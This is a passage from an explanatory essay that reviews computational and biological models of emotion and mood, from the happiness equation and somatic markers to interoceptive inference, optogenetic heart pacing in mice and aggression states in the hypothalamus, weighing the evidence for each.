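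The model also calculates how intense an emotion is. It multiplies an average of the numerical appraisals, such as suddenness and relevance to the goal, by a surprise factor:

surprise = (1 − p)(1 − d) + p × d

Here p is the probability the agent gave the predicted outcome, and d is how far the actual outcome differs from the predicted one. Both range from 0 to 1. If the agent was certain that the light would go off and it does, p is 1 and d is 0, so the surprise factor and the intensity are both 0. If the light stays on, d is 1 and the surprise factor is 1. If the agent had given its prediction a probability of only 0.6, the surprise factor would be 0.6 if the light stayed on and 0.4 if it went off.

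In many earlier programs, designers added emotion as an extra part because a theory required it. Marinier and colleagues argue that an agent needs appraisals anyway, because it can't decide what to attend to without judging what is relevant, or notice a failed action without comparing the result with a prediction. Emotion would then be a by-product of ordinary control. This is a good reason to think that emotion and reasoning share some mechanisms. However, Marinier and colleagues checked only that the program behaved as the theories say it should, not that it matched people's emotions, and they acknowledge that they had little evidence to guide their choice of intensity formula. The model shows that an appraisal theory can be stated precisely enough for a computer to run it, but doesn't show whether frightened or angry people go through these steps.

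### Four chemicals and four quantities in learning

The other work that von Haugwitz and colleagues rely on concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions are worth taking. Such an agent keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect. After each outcome it calculates the reward prediction error, which is the reward it received minus the reward it expected, and moves its estimate by a fraction of that error. In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that four chemicals in the brain, all of which researchers have linked to emotion, control separate quantities in this process:

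- Dopamine carries the prediction error itself. If someone expects 4 units of reward and receives 10, the error is 6.
- Acetylcholine sets the learning rate, the fraction of the error that goes into the new estimate. With a rate of 0.1 the estimate rises from 4 to 4.6, and with a rate of 0.5 it rises to 7.
- Serotonin sets how much future rewards count. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 7.3 now. If each step halves its value, it is worth 1.25.
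- Noradrenaline sets how random choices are. An agent may pick the better of two options nearly every time, or often try the other one in case it has improved.

No single setting is best everywhere. A high learning rate helps when conditions change quickly, but in stable conditions it makes the agent overreact to chance events. The brain would therefore benefit from adjusting these settings, and von Haugwitz and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion has an evolutionary advantage.

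Doya's scheme assigns computational roles to particular chemicals in a way that experimenters can test, but it is probably too simple. Other researchers associate dopamine with wanting as well as with prediction errors, and link low serotonin to poor learning from bad outcomes, which isn't the role Doya gave it. The scheme is also more about learning than emotion. Even if noradrenaline makes choices less random and rises when people are frightened, it doesn't follow that fear is a setting for how random choices are.

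### The happiness equation

The best-known model in this field predicts how happy people say they are from moment to moment. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people to choose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. The model is:

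Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

In this equation, t is the current trial, and each Σ sums over trials j from the first to the current one. CR is the certain reward if the person chose it, and EV is the average of the gamble's two outcomes if they chose to gamble. RPE, the reward prediction error, is the actual outcome minus EV. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline, and the other weights show how strongly each quantity affects them. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of older trials, so each sum is a leaky integrator that updates once per trial.

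Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, later repeated the experiment in euros, with happiness on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average estimates were 0.60 for the baseline, 0.14 for certain rewards, 0.06 for expected values, 0.15 for prediction errors and 0.81 for the forgetting factor. With these values, three gambles in a row might go as follows:

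| Gamble | Outcome | EV | RPE | Immediate effect | Predicted happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win €1 or nothing | Wins €1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.105 | 0.705 |
| Win or lose €0.60 | Loses €0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.090 | 0.595 |
| Lose €0.80 or nothing | Nothing | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.036 | 0.632 |

The first gamble raises happiness 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.105 above the baseline. By the second gamble this effect has shrunk to 0.81 × 0.105 = 0.085, and the new loss subtracts 0.090, so happiness falls just below the baseline. The third gamble earns nothing, but predicted happiness rises because the person might have lost 80 cents.

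A promising gamble makes people happier while they wait, but it also makes any given outcome more disappointing. With the weights above, the combined effect on happiness is 0.15 times the outcome minus 0.09 times the expected value. Rutledge and colleagues apply this to a delayed flight. Suppose each hour of delay counts like the loss of a euro. An unexpected one-hour delay lowers happiness by 0.15. If the airline first warns of a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, the expected loss is 3, and learning that the delay is only one hour leaves passengers 0.12 above where they started. But the warning lowers their happiness by 0.18 until then, and they might choose another airline next time.

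In the main experiment, 26 people made 150 choices each in a brain scanner. Their money rose from £20 to about £28.50 on average, but their happiness did not. The model accounted for 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound just won. Two smaller experiments tested alternative explanations. In one, the screen always showed participants' total earnings, in case the ratings only reflected people's guesses about how much they had made. The results were similar. In the other, half the gambles ended without revealing the outcome, and people were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value.

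Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version into a smartphone game, which 18,420 people played. They divided the players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. Weights from the scanner experiment also predicted ratings in the other experiments, though less accurately, explaining a median of at least 23% of the variation.

The brain scans only partly connected the model to a mechanism. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons, followed the same three quantities and correlated with later happiness. But a statistical test did not show that the rewards affected happiness through this activity. While people considered how happy they were, their ratings correlated instead with activity in the right anterior insula, which also helps people sense the state of their bodies. A drug that raises dopamine made small rewards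 increase happiness about as much as larger ones, which is some evidence that dopamine plays a causal role.

### Mood as an estimate of momentum

The happiness equation describes how mood responds to events but doesn't explain why people have moods. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a mood estimates whether things are generally getting better or worse, and that this estimate helps people and animals learn.

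Their main example is an animal that feeds from many fruit trees. In spring, all the trees bear more fruit. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have to discover this separately for each tree. An animal with moods is pleasantly surprised at the first few trees, and its mood improves. The next fruit then seems better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster.

As a simplified example, suppose every tree used to bear 10 fruits and now bears 14, and on each visit the animal moves its expectation for that tree a quarter of the way towards the number it seems to find. Without a mood, it expects 11 fruits from each tree after one visit. Now suppose its mood moves halfway towards the size of the latest surprise after each visit, and half of its mood is added to the number of fruits it seems to find. After one visit to each tree, it expects 11 fruits from the first, 11.25 from the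 second and 11.44 from the third.

The same calculation shows how moods might go wrong. If the whole mood is added instead of half, the mood rises by 2 at each new tree and never settles. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such runaway feedback might contribute to bipolar disorder. A good mood makes outcomes seem better, which improves the mood further, until expectations are so high that ordinary outcomes disappoint and the process reverses. They suggest that depression might instead arise when someone learns less from bad outcomes than from good ones, and so stays too optimistic and keeps being disappointed.

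One experiment tested whether moods change how people value rewards. Participants learned to play one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the wheel, while losers preferred the ones they had played before it. The wheel was unrelated to the machines, so the mood it caused seems to have biased what these people learned.

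But mood might instead represent the average reward available, minus the effort of getting it, as in a more recent model. In a place where life is steadily good, mood should return to normal once people are used to the place if it represents momentum, but stay high if it represents this average. The old observation that people adapt to good fortune favours the momentum account.

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, suggest why evolution might have favoured such adaptation. They simulated agents whose internal reward depended partly on how an outcome compared with their expectations and with a level they aspired to. In many environments these agents learned faster than agents that responded only to actual reward, because dissatisfaction made them try new actions. They did worse if their aspirations were too high, or if many options were nearly alike.

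### Whether happiness follows reward or learning

Participants in the gambling experiments had nothing to learn, since the screen always showed the odds. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task that separates learning from reward. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points they would get if each car won, but had to learn from experience which car won more often. The number of points was random, so it did not help them predict the next race.

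This gives two kinds of prediction error. The probability prediction error is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the estimated chance of winning, and a person needs it to learn about the cars. The reward prediction error is the points received minus the points expected. If someone thinks their car has an 80% chance of winning and it wins, the probability prediction error is 0.2 whatever the payout. The reward prediction error is 2 if the car pays 10 points and 10 if it pays 50.

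People considered the size of the payout when they chose a car, but it was only weakly related to how happy they were afterwards. A model using estimated chances and probability prediction errors accounted for 58% of the variation in happiness when the better car stayed the same, and 62% when it changed every twenty races. The equivalent model based on points accounted for 43% and 48%.

The paper's title claims a little more than this. A count of recent wins and losses, with no estimate of probability, predicted happiness about equally well, with 57% and 63%. People may have been happy because they won, rather than because they learned something about the cars from winning. Blain and Rutledge answer that surprise had a small extra effect when the better car stayed the same, but they found no such effect when it kept changing. The experiment is much better evidence that reward size can be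 irrelevant to happiness than that happiness follows learning.

Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that mood helps people learn. When the better car kept changing, participants sensibly gave more weight to recent races, and their average learning rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47. If mood tracked conditions to help people learn, their happiness should also have come to depend more on recent events. But the forgetting factor for happiness hardly changed, from 0.59 to 0.63. How long past events affected a person's happiness seemed to be a fairly stable trait.

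### How well the models hold up

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues published their plan before they collected data from 50 people, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Their results confirmed that all three weights were positive and that prediction errors mattered more than expected values. The model accounted for 54% of the variation, but it did not clearly beat its competitors, although it had in the original study. It was the best of nine models for only 26% of participants. For another 20%, the best model used only outcomes, not expectations.

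Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, examined whether the models are good enough for studying patients. They began by generating artificial ratings from known parameters and checking whether fitting a model recovered those parameters. Fitting recovered the baseline and the weight of outcomes well, but it was much less accurate for the effect of mood on how people perceive outcomes, which is essential to Eldar and colleagues' theory. It could not reliably detect whether good and bad outcomes had different weights.

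They then tested 163 healthy volunteers, most of them twice, two weeks apart. Some did a lottery task and others answered quiz questions. Many also did puzzles in which any of three answers could be defended, so the experimenters could decide in advance when to tell people they were right. The weight of outcomes was reasonably stable over the two weeks, and so was baseline mood, except in the lottery. The forgetting factor was barely stable. The effect of mood on perceived outcomes was unstable and averaged about zero.

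Although expectations are central to the theory, the selected model did not include them, even in the lottery, where expected values are easy to calculate. The model outperformed a straight line, which represents mood drifting steadily over the session, for only 54% of people in the lottery and about 70% in the other tasks. People's moods tend to sink during tedious experiments, so a model has to do better than this line to show that it has captured a response to events.

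Carrillo and colleagues may have found no role for expectations because of their design, which inserted an unrelated choice between each outcome and the mood rating and asked for a rating on every trial. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, kept closer to the original procedure and found the original pattern in over a thousand people. Their model accounted for 64% to 69% of the variation in three non-clinical samples and 47% in a clinical one, some of which must have come from its term for drift. They also found that prediction errors affected mood less in people with more depression-specific symptoms and more in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms, though these correlations were small.

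Recent outcomes clearly affect how happy people say they are. There is good evidence that expectations also affect these ratings when people give them soon after a gamble, but the effect may be less reliable in other settings. The evidence is weakest for the claim that mood in turn changes how people perceive rewards. However, Carrillo and colleagues point out that their tasks involved no learning, and mood may matter more when there is something to learn.

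### Ratings, shame and grief

These models predict how people rate their happiness on a slider, and a critic may object that a rating is not an emotion. Someone might report being happy after a win because they think they ought to be. This is less likely in the smartphone game, because the players were anonymous and unpaid, and the pattern appeared even in each player's first rating. Outside the laboratory, we also usually rely on people's reports as evidence of what they feel. But the equation has no term for how a feeling becomes a report, so it would fit the ratings equally well if people were judging their recent luck and calling the result happiness.

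Some modellers acknowledge this gap. *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, a simulation study of how happiness might evolve, says its models obviously lack any subjectivity. Dubey and colleagues call their better learners "less happy" only because they define an agent's happiness as the internal reward it receives, a definition they admit is simplistic.

The happiness equation's single scale is also a serious limitation. Losing a bet, letting down a friend and hearing of a death can all push the slider down, but they feel different and lead to different behaviour. An ashamed person may hide, while a grieving one may look for company. The equation also lets a large enough gain make up for any loss, but no sum of money compensates for a bereavement as it might for a lost bet. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, a loss has almost no effect after ten trials. Stretching the time scale to months would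 still not explain why grief is about a particular person whom nobody else can replace.

Researchers have begun to add social emotions. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that a partner's winnings affect people's happiness and that unequal outcomes reduce it, even for the person who does better. How strongly inequality affected someone's happiness also predicted how generous they were in a separate game. A study of guilt, *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, also used happiness ratings, to test whether a bad result affects people differently depending on who made the choice that led to it. These experiments include some of the causes of guilt, but they are still used to predict happiness rather than guilt.

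Appraisal models are better suited to telling emotions apart, because they record who caused an event and what it means for the person. On Scherer's list, shame and guilt depend on having fallen short of one's own standards. Marinier and colleagues' program leaves out both dimensions that concern standards, so it could not distinguish shame from other unhappiness at one's own mistake. A programmer could add them, but the program would then need an account of how people acquire standards and apply them to themselves. Scherer's list does not name grief; the nearest entries are sadness and despair.

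### What a good fit is evidence for

If the happiness equation fitted everyone's ratings perfectly, that would establish the simulation claim for this small part of emotional life, but not the explanation claim. Better evidence for an explanation comes from experiments that changed one part of the process and observed the effect, such as by hiding the outcomes or giving people a drug that raises dopamine. Activity in the striatum also supports an explanation, although nobody has yet shown that it causes the changes in people's happiness.

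The identity claim, that a mood is itself a computation, needs more evidence than a good fit to a leaky integrator, since the same model also fits a cooling cup of tea. On the mechanistic account, a mood would have to have the function of keeping a running record for another process to use, and that record would have to be capable of being wrong. The theory of momentum matters because it would give moods such a function, speeding up learning, and therefore a way to be wrong. If a lucky streak at roulette makes every later bet look promising to a gambler, the gambler's mood is in error, because a roulette wheel has no momentum. But the evidence for this function is weaker than the evidence that moods respond to surprises. The wheel-of-fortune experiment found the bias only in emotionally unstable people, Carrillo and colleagues found no average effect of mood on perceived outcomes, and the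 period over which past outcomes affected people's happiness did not shorten when the racing cars became less predictable.

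## The body in emotion: heart, hormones and lasting brain states

The happiness equation has no term for a racing heart or a rush of adrenaline, although most people would mention both when describing fear. In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), the American psychologist William James argued that an emotion is our feeling of bodily changes as they happen, so that "we feel sorry because we cry, angry because we strike ...". In his account, the sight of a bear produces the bodily changes directly, and our feeling of them is the fear, whereas the common-sense view is that we meet the bear, feel frightened and then run.

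The argument has four steps:

1. Some sights and sounds cause widespread bodily changes before we have any emotion. If a dark shape moves in the woods, we catch our breath before we form a clear idea of danger. As a boy, James fainted at the sight of a bucket of horse's blood, although he had felt only curiosity about it.
2. We feel every one of these changes, clearly or dimly, as it happens.
3. If we imagine a strong emotion and then take away the feelings of its bodily symptoms, only a cold judgement remains. Rage without a flushed face, clenched teeth or an urge to act would just be the opinion that someone deserves punishment.
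4. So the emotion is the feeling of the bodily changes.

James applied his theory only to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, and set aside quieter ones such as the pleasure of solving a problem. He considered the objection that people feel shame about breaking conventions, even though no nervous system could have evolved to detect conventions. He replied that a reaction that evolved for one purpose can acquire new triggers, and that other people's attitudes have always mattered to us.

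The third step is the weakest, because it shows at most that bodily feelings are a necessary part of strong emotions. Someone who has just run for a bus also has a pounding heart and shallow breath, but may not be afraid. James thought each emotion might have its own overall pattern of bodily changes, which would distinguish fear from the effects of running, but he argued only that such patterns were possible.

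Computationalists can accept much of this theory. If the body's role in fear is to send signals to the brain, then a heartbeat is an input, like light on the retina, and the brain may compute with it. The theory would be a problem for them only if the body contributed something that no signal could replace.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily signals help people make decisions. A somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that experience has linked to the likely outcome of an option. An example is a sinking stomach at the thought of lending money to an unreliable cousin. Damasio allowed that markers may be unconscious, and that the brain may use an "as-if loop", in which it represents a bodily state without producing it in the body.

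Much of the debate concerns a card game. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, describe the game and the experiment they had published in 1997. Players choose 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100, but losses on every ten cards total $1,250 on average. Every card in the other two decks wins $50, and losses on every ten cards total $250. Players therefore lose an average of $25 per card from the $100 decks and gain $25 per card from the $50 decks.

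Healthy players began to sweat slightly more before choosing from a bad deck, which the experimenters measured as a rise in the skin's electrical conductance. They also began to prefer the good decks, apparently before they could say which ones were good. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, showed no such rise in conductance and kept choosing badly, even though several of them had worked out which decks were bad.

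The 1997 experimenters had asked players only general questions about what they knew and felt. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) had 20 students play the same game and answer a detailed questionnaire after the first 20 cards and then after every ten. Most players already knew of a good deck the first time they answered the questionnaire, and they reported this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it. Another 20 students answered the original questions, and their results matched those from 1997, so those questions had probably missed much of what players knew.

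Maia and McClelland also explained the rest of the evidence differently. The sweating could be a reaction to conscious knowledge, or to risk, since the bad decks also had more variable outcomes. In a version of the game where the good decks varied more, players sweated more before choosing those. The patients may have had trouble abandoning a choice that had started well, since one of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, of $1,250. When other researchers reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, such patients did about as well as healthy people.

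Bechara and colleagues replied that the hypothesis had never required players to be ignorant. Its main claim is that knowledge needs an emotional signal, conscious or not, to produce good decisions. This would explain why patients who knew the right answer still chose badly. They added that abandoning a choice also requires a "stop" signal, which could be a somatic marker. Their reply describes the hypothesis fairly, but it makes the patients' behaviour weaker evidence for it, because a failure at any step between knowledge and action could produce the same result.

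Later measurements have not supported the somatic marker hypothesis. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, recorded skin conductance and knowledge in the same players. Conductance did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage, although the players did well. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) used a task in which the odds changed, and its skin measurements did not support the hypothesis either. Bodily signals other than sweat might still guide decisions, but the card game no longer provides good evidence that they do.

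### How the brain might estimate a heartbeat

Damasio's theory did not specify how the brain gets from bodily signals to an emotion. Interoceptive inference, which Anil Seth, Karl Friston, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons have developed in related forms, is more exact. In this theory, the brain has no direct access to the state of the body. It predicts the signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and uses the differences between the predicted and actual signals to revise its estimate of that state. Seth and Friston (2016) explain in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* that the size of each revision depends on precision, a measure of reliability equal to 1 divided by the variance.

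As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats per minute, with a standard deviation of 5. The signal from the heart indicates 90, but it is noisier, with a standard deviation of 10. The precisions are 1/25 = 0.04 for the prediction and 1/100 = 0.01 for the signal. The best estimate weights each figure by its precision:

estimate = (0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × 90) / (0.04 + 0.01) = 74

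The signal is 20 beats per minute higher than predicted, but it has only a fifth of the total precision, so the estimate rises by only 4. If the person attends to their heart and the signal's standard deviation falls to 5, the two precisions are equal and the estimate is 80. If the brain wrongly treats a noisy signal as precise, the person will perceive changes in heart rate that have not happened.

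The brain can also reduce the difference by changing the body. If it predicts a faster heartbeat, reflexes can speed the heart up until the signal matches the prediction. Seth and Friston give the example of blushing, in which reflexes widen the blood vessels to match what the brain predicts for embarrassment.

According to the theory, an emotion depends on what the brain takes to be the cause of the bodily signals, so an estimate of heart rate alone is not an emotion. Suppose someone's heart races in 90% of dangerous moments and 5% of safe ones. On a quiet path, where there is danger 1% of the time, a racing heart raises the probability of danger to only 15%. If a growl has already made danger 50% likely, a racing heart raises it to 95%. This would explain why the runner at the bus stop isn't afraid. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) warns against a common simplification of the theory, that emotions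 are prediction errors. In the theory, the brain uses these errors to infer a state, and that state is the emotion.

Interoceptive inference turns James's idea into an explicitly computational theory, with inputs, a rule and the possibility of error. In *Modeling and controlling the body in maladaptive ways*, Barca, Maisto and Pezzulo (2023) point out that people can have interoceptive illusions, such as feeling more tired than their physical condition warrants.

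The evidence for this theory is less impressive than its mathematics. Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that direct evidence was still missing. *Skipping a Beat* has since reported that the brain's electrical response to heartbeats reflects predictions. Smith, Kuplicki and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian computational model reveals a failure to adapt interoceptive precision estimates*, fitted such a model to data from people tapping along with their own heartbeat, sometimes while holding their breath. Their model suggests that patients with depression, anxiety, eating disorders or addictions fail to adjust their precision estimates for heartbeat signals when conditions change. These results fit the theory but don't show that changing a heartbeat changes an emotion.

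### Speeding up a mouse's heart

An experiment on mice came much closer to showing this. Drugs that speed up the heart usually affect the brain too, so it is hard to tell which effect makes an animal anxious. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided this problem by using a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into heart muscle cells. The mice wore a small vest with a light that shone through the skin, and each flash produced a heartbeat. The light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second, then stopped for a second and a half. Control mice wore the same vest but lacked the protein.

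A fast heartbeat did not seem to be unpleasant to the mice in itself. When the light that sped up their hearts came on in only one half of a box, the 16 paced mice spent as much time there as the 16 controls. But on a raised maze, where mice normally feel safer between walls, the paced mice spent less time on the open arms while the light was flashing. They also avoided the middle of an open arena.

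The clearest result came from thirsty mice that had learned to press a lever for water. With no risk of a shock, the eight paced mice pressed as often as the eight controls. When 10% of presses gave a mild shock instead of water, the controls carried on as before, but the paced mice slowed down, and three of them stopped pressing before the end. The controls became this cautious only when the risk of a shock rose to 30%. Pacing at 660 beats per minute, which is within a mouse's normal range, did not make mice more anxious in the maze or the arena.

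Hsueh and colleagues then looked for the brain region involved and found that pacing increased activity in the posterior insula, which receives signals from inside the body. They used a second light to silence this region in six paced mice. All six completed the task with the shocks, although they pressed more slowly than they did without shocks. Only one of six paced mice with a normally working insula completed it. Silencing a region at the front of the brain made no difference. Silencing the insula in mice without pacing didn't make them bolder, so it had probably blocked the effect of the heartbeat rather than calming the mice in general.

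These results support James's view that a bodily change can contribute to an emotional state but count against the simplest version of his theory, since the same heartbeat had no visible effect where there was nothing to fear. They fit interoceptive inference well, because a racing heart should matter more when danger is already likely. They also fit a simpler theory in which a fast heartbeat strengthens whatever reaction is already under way. Hsueh and colleagues don't know what route the signal takes to the insula, and they measured behaviour, which does not establish what the mice felt.

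In this experiment the insula seems to use the heart's rhythm as a signal, although the heart's own function is still to pump blood.

### An aggressive state in the hypothalamus

The effect of pacing was easiest to see while the light was flashing, but many emotional states outlast their causes. A mouse that has fought an intruder stays ready to fight after the intruder has gone. Part of the explanation may lie in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control hunger, mating and aggression. Stimulating one group of its neurons makes male mice attack, and silencing them stops attacks. Yet when researchers recorded from these neurons individually, very few were active specifically during an attack.

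Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, therefore studied the neurons as a population. They used recordings from six mice that carried miniature microscopes on their heads while meeting unfamiliar mice. A statistical model reduced the activity of the recorded neurons to seven or eight quantities that change over time. Most of these faded within seconds, but one had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, so it behaved like a leaky integrator with a very slow leak. On a scale from 0 to 1, this slow quantity averaged 0.30 when the mouse sniffed an intruder, 0.66 when it mounted the intruder to show dominance, and 0.82 when it attacked. When the intruder left, the quantity fell over tens of seconds.

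In dynamical systems terms, this is an approximate line attractor. The state of the population behaves like a ball in a long, almost level gully. A ball pushed up the side rolls back down, but one pushed along the gully stays close to where it stopped. Its position along the gully can therefore store a quantity that varies by degrees, such as how aggressive the mouse is. In a perfect line attractor this position would never drift, but in mice it drifts slowly. Mice with slower drift (a longer time constant) were more aggressive. Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in a neighbouring region that controls mating, where neurons responded briefly to particular actions.

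These recordings could not show whether the neurons themselves store the quantity or only reflect slow signals from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by changing the neurons' activity directly. They had to hold each mouse's head still, so the mouse could not fight. Instead, it watched other mice fight, which produces the same line attractor. After the fight, the researchers removed the other mice and used finely focused light to activate five chosen neurons at a time, in pulses 20 seconds apart.

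If each pulse adds 1 to a quantity that then decays, the build-up depends on the time constant of the decay. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of the quantity remains when the next pulse arrives, so the first three pulses raise it to 1, 1.82 and 2.49. With a time constant of 5 seconds, only 2% remains, so the quantity never rises much above 1.

The mice's brains behaved in roughly this way. When the pulses activated neurons that contribute to the slow quantity, activity persisted between pulses and built up over the first three, but not after that. When the pulses activated neurons that contribute to one of the fast quantities, the activity soon died away and the population returned to where it had been on the line just before the pulse, even if earlier pulses had moved it from its starting position. Neurons that the light had not targeted also took part in the build-up, which suggests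 that connections between the cells help to maintain it.

This is good evidence that the hypothalamus adds up inputs and stores the total. The level of activity in these neurons also seems to affect behaviour, because in earlier experiments increasingly strong stimulation of them produced sniffing, then mounting, then attack. The stored state can also be wrong, for instance if a mouse stays ready to fight when its cage mate returns. So the state is a reasonable candidate for computation on the mechanistic account, as well as a standard example of a dynamical system.

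Vinograd and colleagues activated five neurons in mice, but it would be an overstatement to say that this made the mice angry. The mice's visible behaviour didn't change, perhaps because they couldn't move their heads and had nobody to attack. The experiment is more informative about how a brain can maintain a level of aggression than about the effects of that level.

### States that outlast the firing of neurons

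A study of fruit flies suggests that some lasting states don't depend on neurons that stay active. Chiu, Robie and colleagues (2025, *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*) used light to stimulate aIPg neurons in female flies for 30 seconds. A sliding door kept the flies apart so that they couldn't provoke one another. When the door opened ten minutes later, they butted and shoved each other more than untreated flies did. In preliminary tests, the effect had disappeared after 30 minutes.

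Activity in the aIPg neurons faded with a time constant of about 5 seconds once the light went off, so practically none of it could have remained after ten minutes. This counts against the obvious explanation that aIPg neurons keep one another active, or exchange signals in a loop with another type called pC1d. Silencing the pC1d neurons didn't shorten the aggression either. More surprisingly, stimulating pC1d neurons together with a third type, pC1e, produced a lasting state, although stimulating pC1d alone made flies aggressive only while the light was on and stimulating pC1e alone didn't make them aggressive at all.

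Something else must store the state. Chiu and colleagues list three general ways an animal can stay in a state: some neurons may keep firing, chemical changes inside cells may fade slowly, or hormones and similar substances may keep circulating. They suspect that neurons further along the circuit store the fly's state, and mention neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release and that can act for minutes. A chemical record would be compatible with computing, like the methyl groups that *E. coli* uses as memory, but someone would still have to show what the fly uses the record for.

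### Good and bad as rates of change

None of these experiments explains what makes an emotional state pleasant or unpleasant. An older idea starts from the body's need to stay in balance. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, or set point. Suppose the ideal energy level is 10 and a meal adds 4. For a hungry animal at level 4, the distance falls from 6 to 2, so the reward is 4. For a well-fed animal at level 9, the distance rises from 1 to 3, so the reward is −2. This explains why food is more pleasant when we are hungry, which a fixed reward for each meal could not.

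The definition concerns change rather than level, so a starving animal that finds a little food is doing well, while a healthy one that loses some is doing badly. Other theories also focus on change. *How mood tunes prediction* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2020) describes mood in terms of momentum in reducing uncertainty about the results of one's actions, and other researchers treat mood as an estimate of whether rewards are improving.

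Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, objects that in most such theories the modeller has to choose the goal or set point. Balduzzi proposes a reference point that the system's own physics determines, which is roughly death, the condition in which nothing the system does responds to anything. The distance from it is a measure of responsiveness. To find it, one would record how much each of the system's actions, including the firing of its neurons, changes when one slightly alters each of its internal settings, such as the strength of a connection. These numbers form a table called a Jacobian. Its scale is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ (lambda) is the logarithm of the scale. Valence is then

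v = Σ (∂λ/∂uᵢ) × (duᵢ/dt)

Each u is an internal signal, such as a pain receptor's activity or a hormone that reflects how much energy is left. The first factor is how strongly responsiveness depends on that signal, and the second is how fast the signal is changing. The sum is positive if the signals are moving the system away from death and negative if they are moving it toward death.

The logarithm makes the same loss count for more when less energy is left. If all of an animal's responses are proportional to its energy signal, a fall from 10 to 9 changes λ by −0.11, while a fall from 2 to 1 changes it by −0.69. Under the simple form of Keramati and Gutkin's definition above, both losses would count equally.

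Because the formula includes only changes that pass through internal signals, it can explain why serious damage and pain don't always occur together. A stroke can destroy part of the brain painlessly, since brain tissue has no pain receptors, and people who have lost a limb can feel severe pain where it used to be. In Balduzzi's computer model of a body, blocking the energy signal reduces the valence of starvation to zero, and driving the signal artificially produces "hunger" in a well-fed body. But the model has feelings only by definition, so these results show that the definition fits known cases without showing that it is correct.

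Constant unpleasantness is a difficult case for the formula. Balduzzi accepts that a system in a steady state has a valence of about zero, however close it is to death. But a toothache that stays the same all afternoon is still unpleasant. Perhaps the internal signals keep fluctuating, or the sufferer keeps forecasting more pain, but these explanations are ad hoc without evidence that either happens. Keramati and Gutkin's reward has the same limitation if we read it as a theory of how pleasant a state feels.

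Balduzzi also restricts valence to systems that run down unless they act to sustain themselves, and therefore concludes that language models have none. This agrees with the enactivist idea that good and bad depend on having something at stake. If this restriction is right, calculating v is not enough for a system to have a valence, although we can still calculate valence.

### Whether emotion is too chemical and too slow to be computation

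Some critics think that the chemistry of emotion rules out computation altogether. They draw on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals and identified a set of basic emotional systems, including seeking, rage, fear, care and play. Panksepp held that these begin in ancient regions deep in the brain, not in the neocortex, which supports reasoning and language. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski uses this research against computationalism. The argument of Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer* (2026), together with the article's introduction, amounts to this:

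1. Emotion arises in the oldest parts of the brain, and it shapes all our conscious experience.
2. Signalling in the brain is chemically complex, slow and closely tied to the rest of the body.
3. All computation is binary logic, made up of yes-or-no steps.
4. Nothing so chemical, slow and bodily can be reduced to such steps.
5. So emotion, and the thought that depends on it, is not computation.

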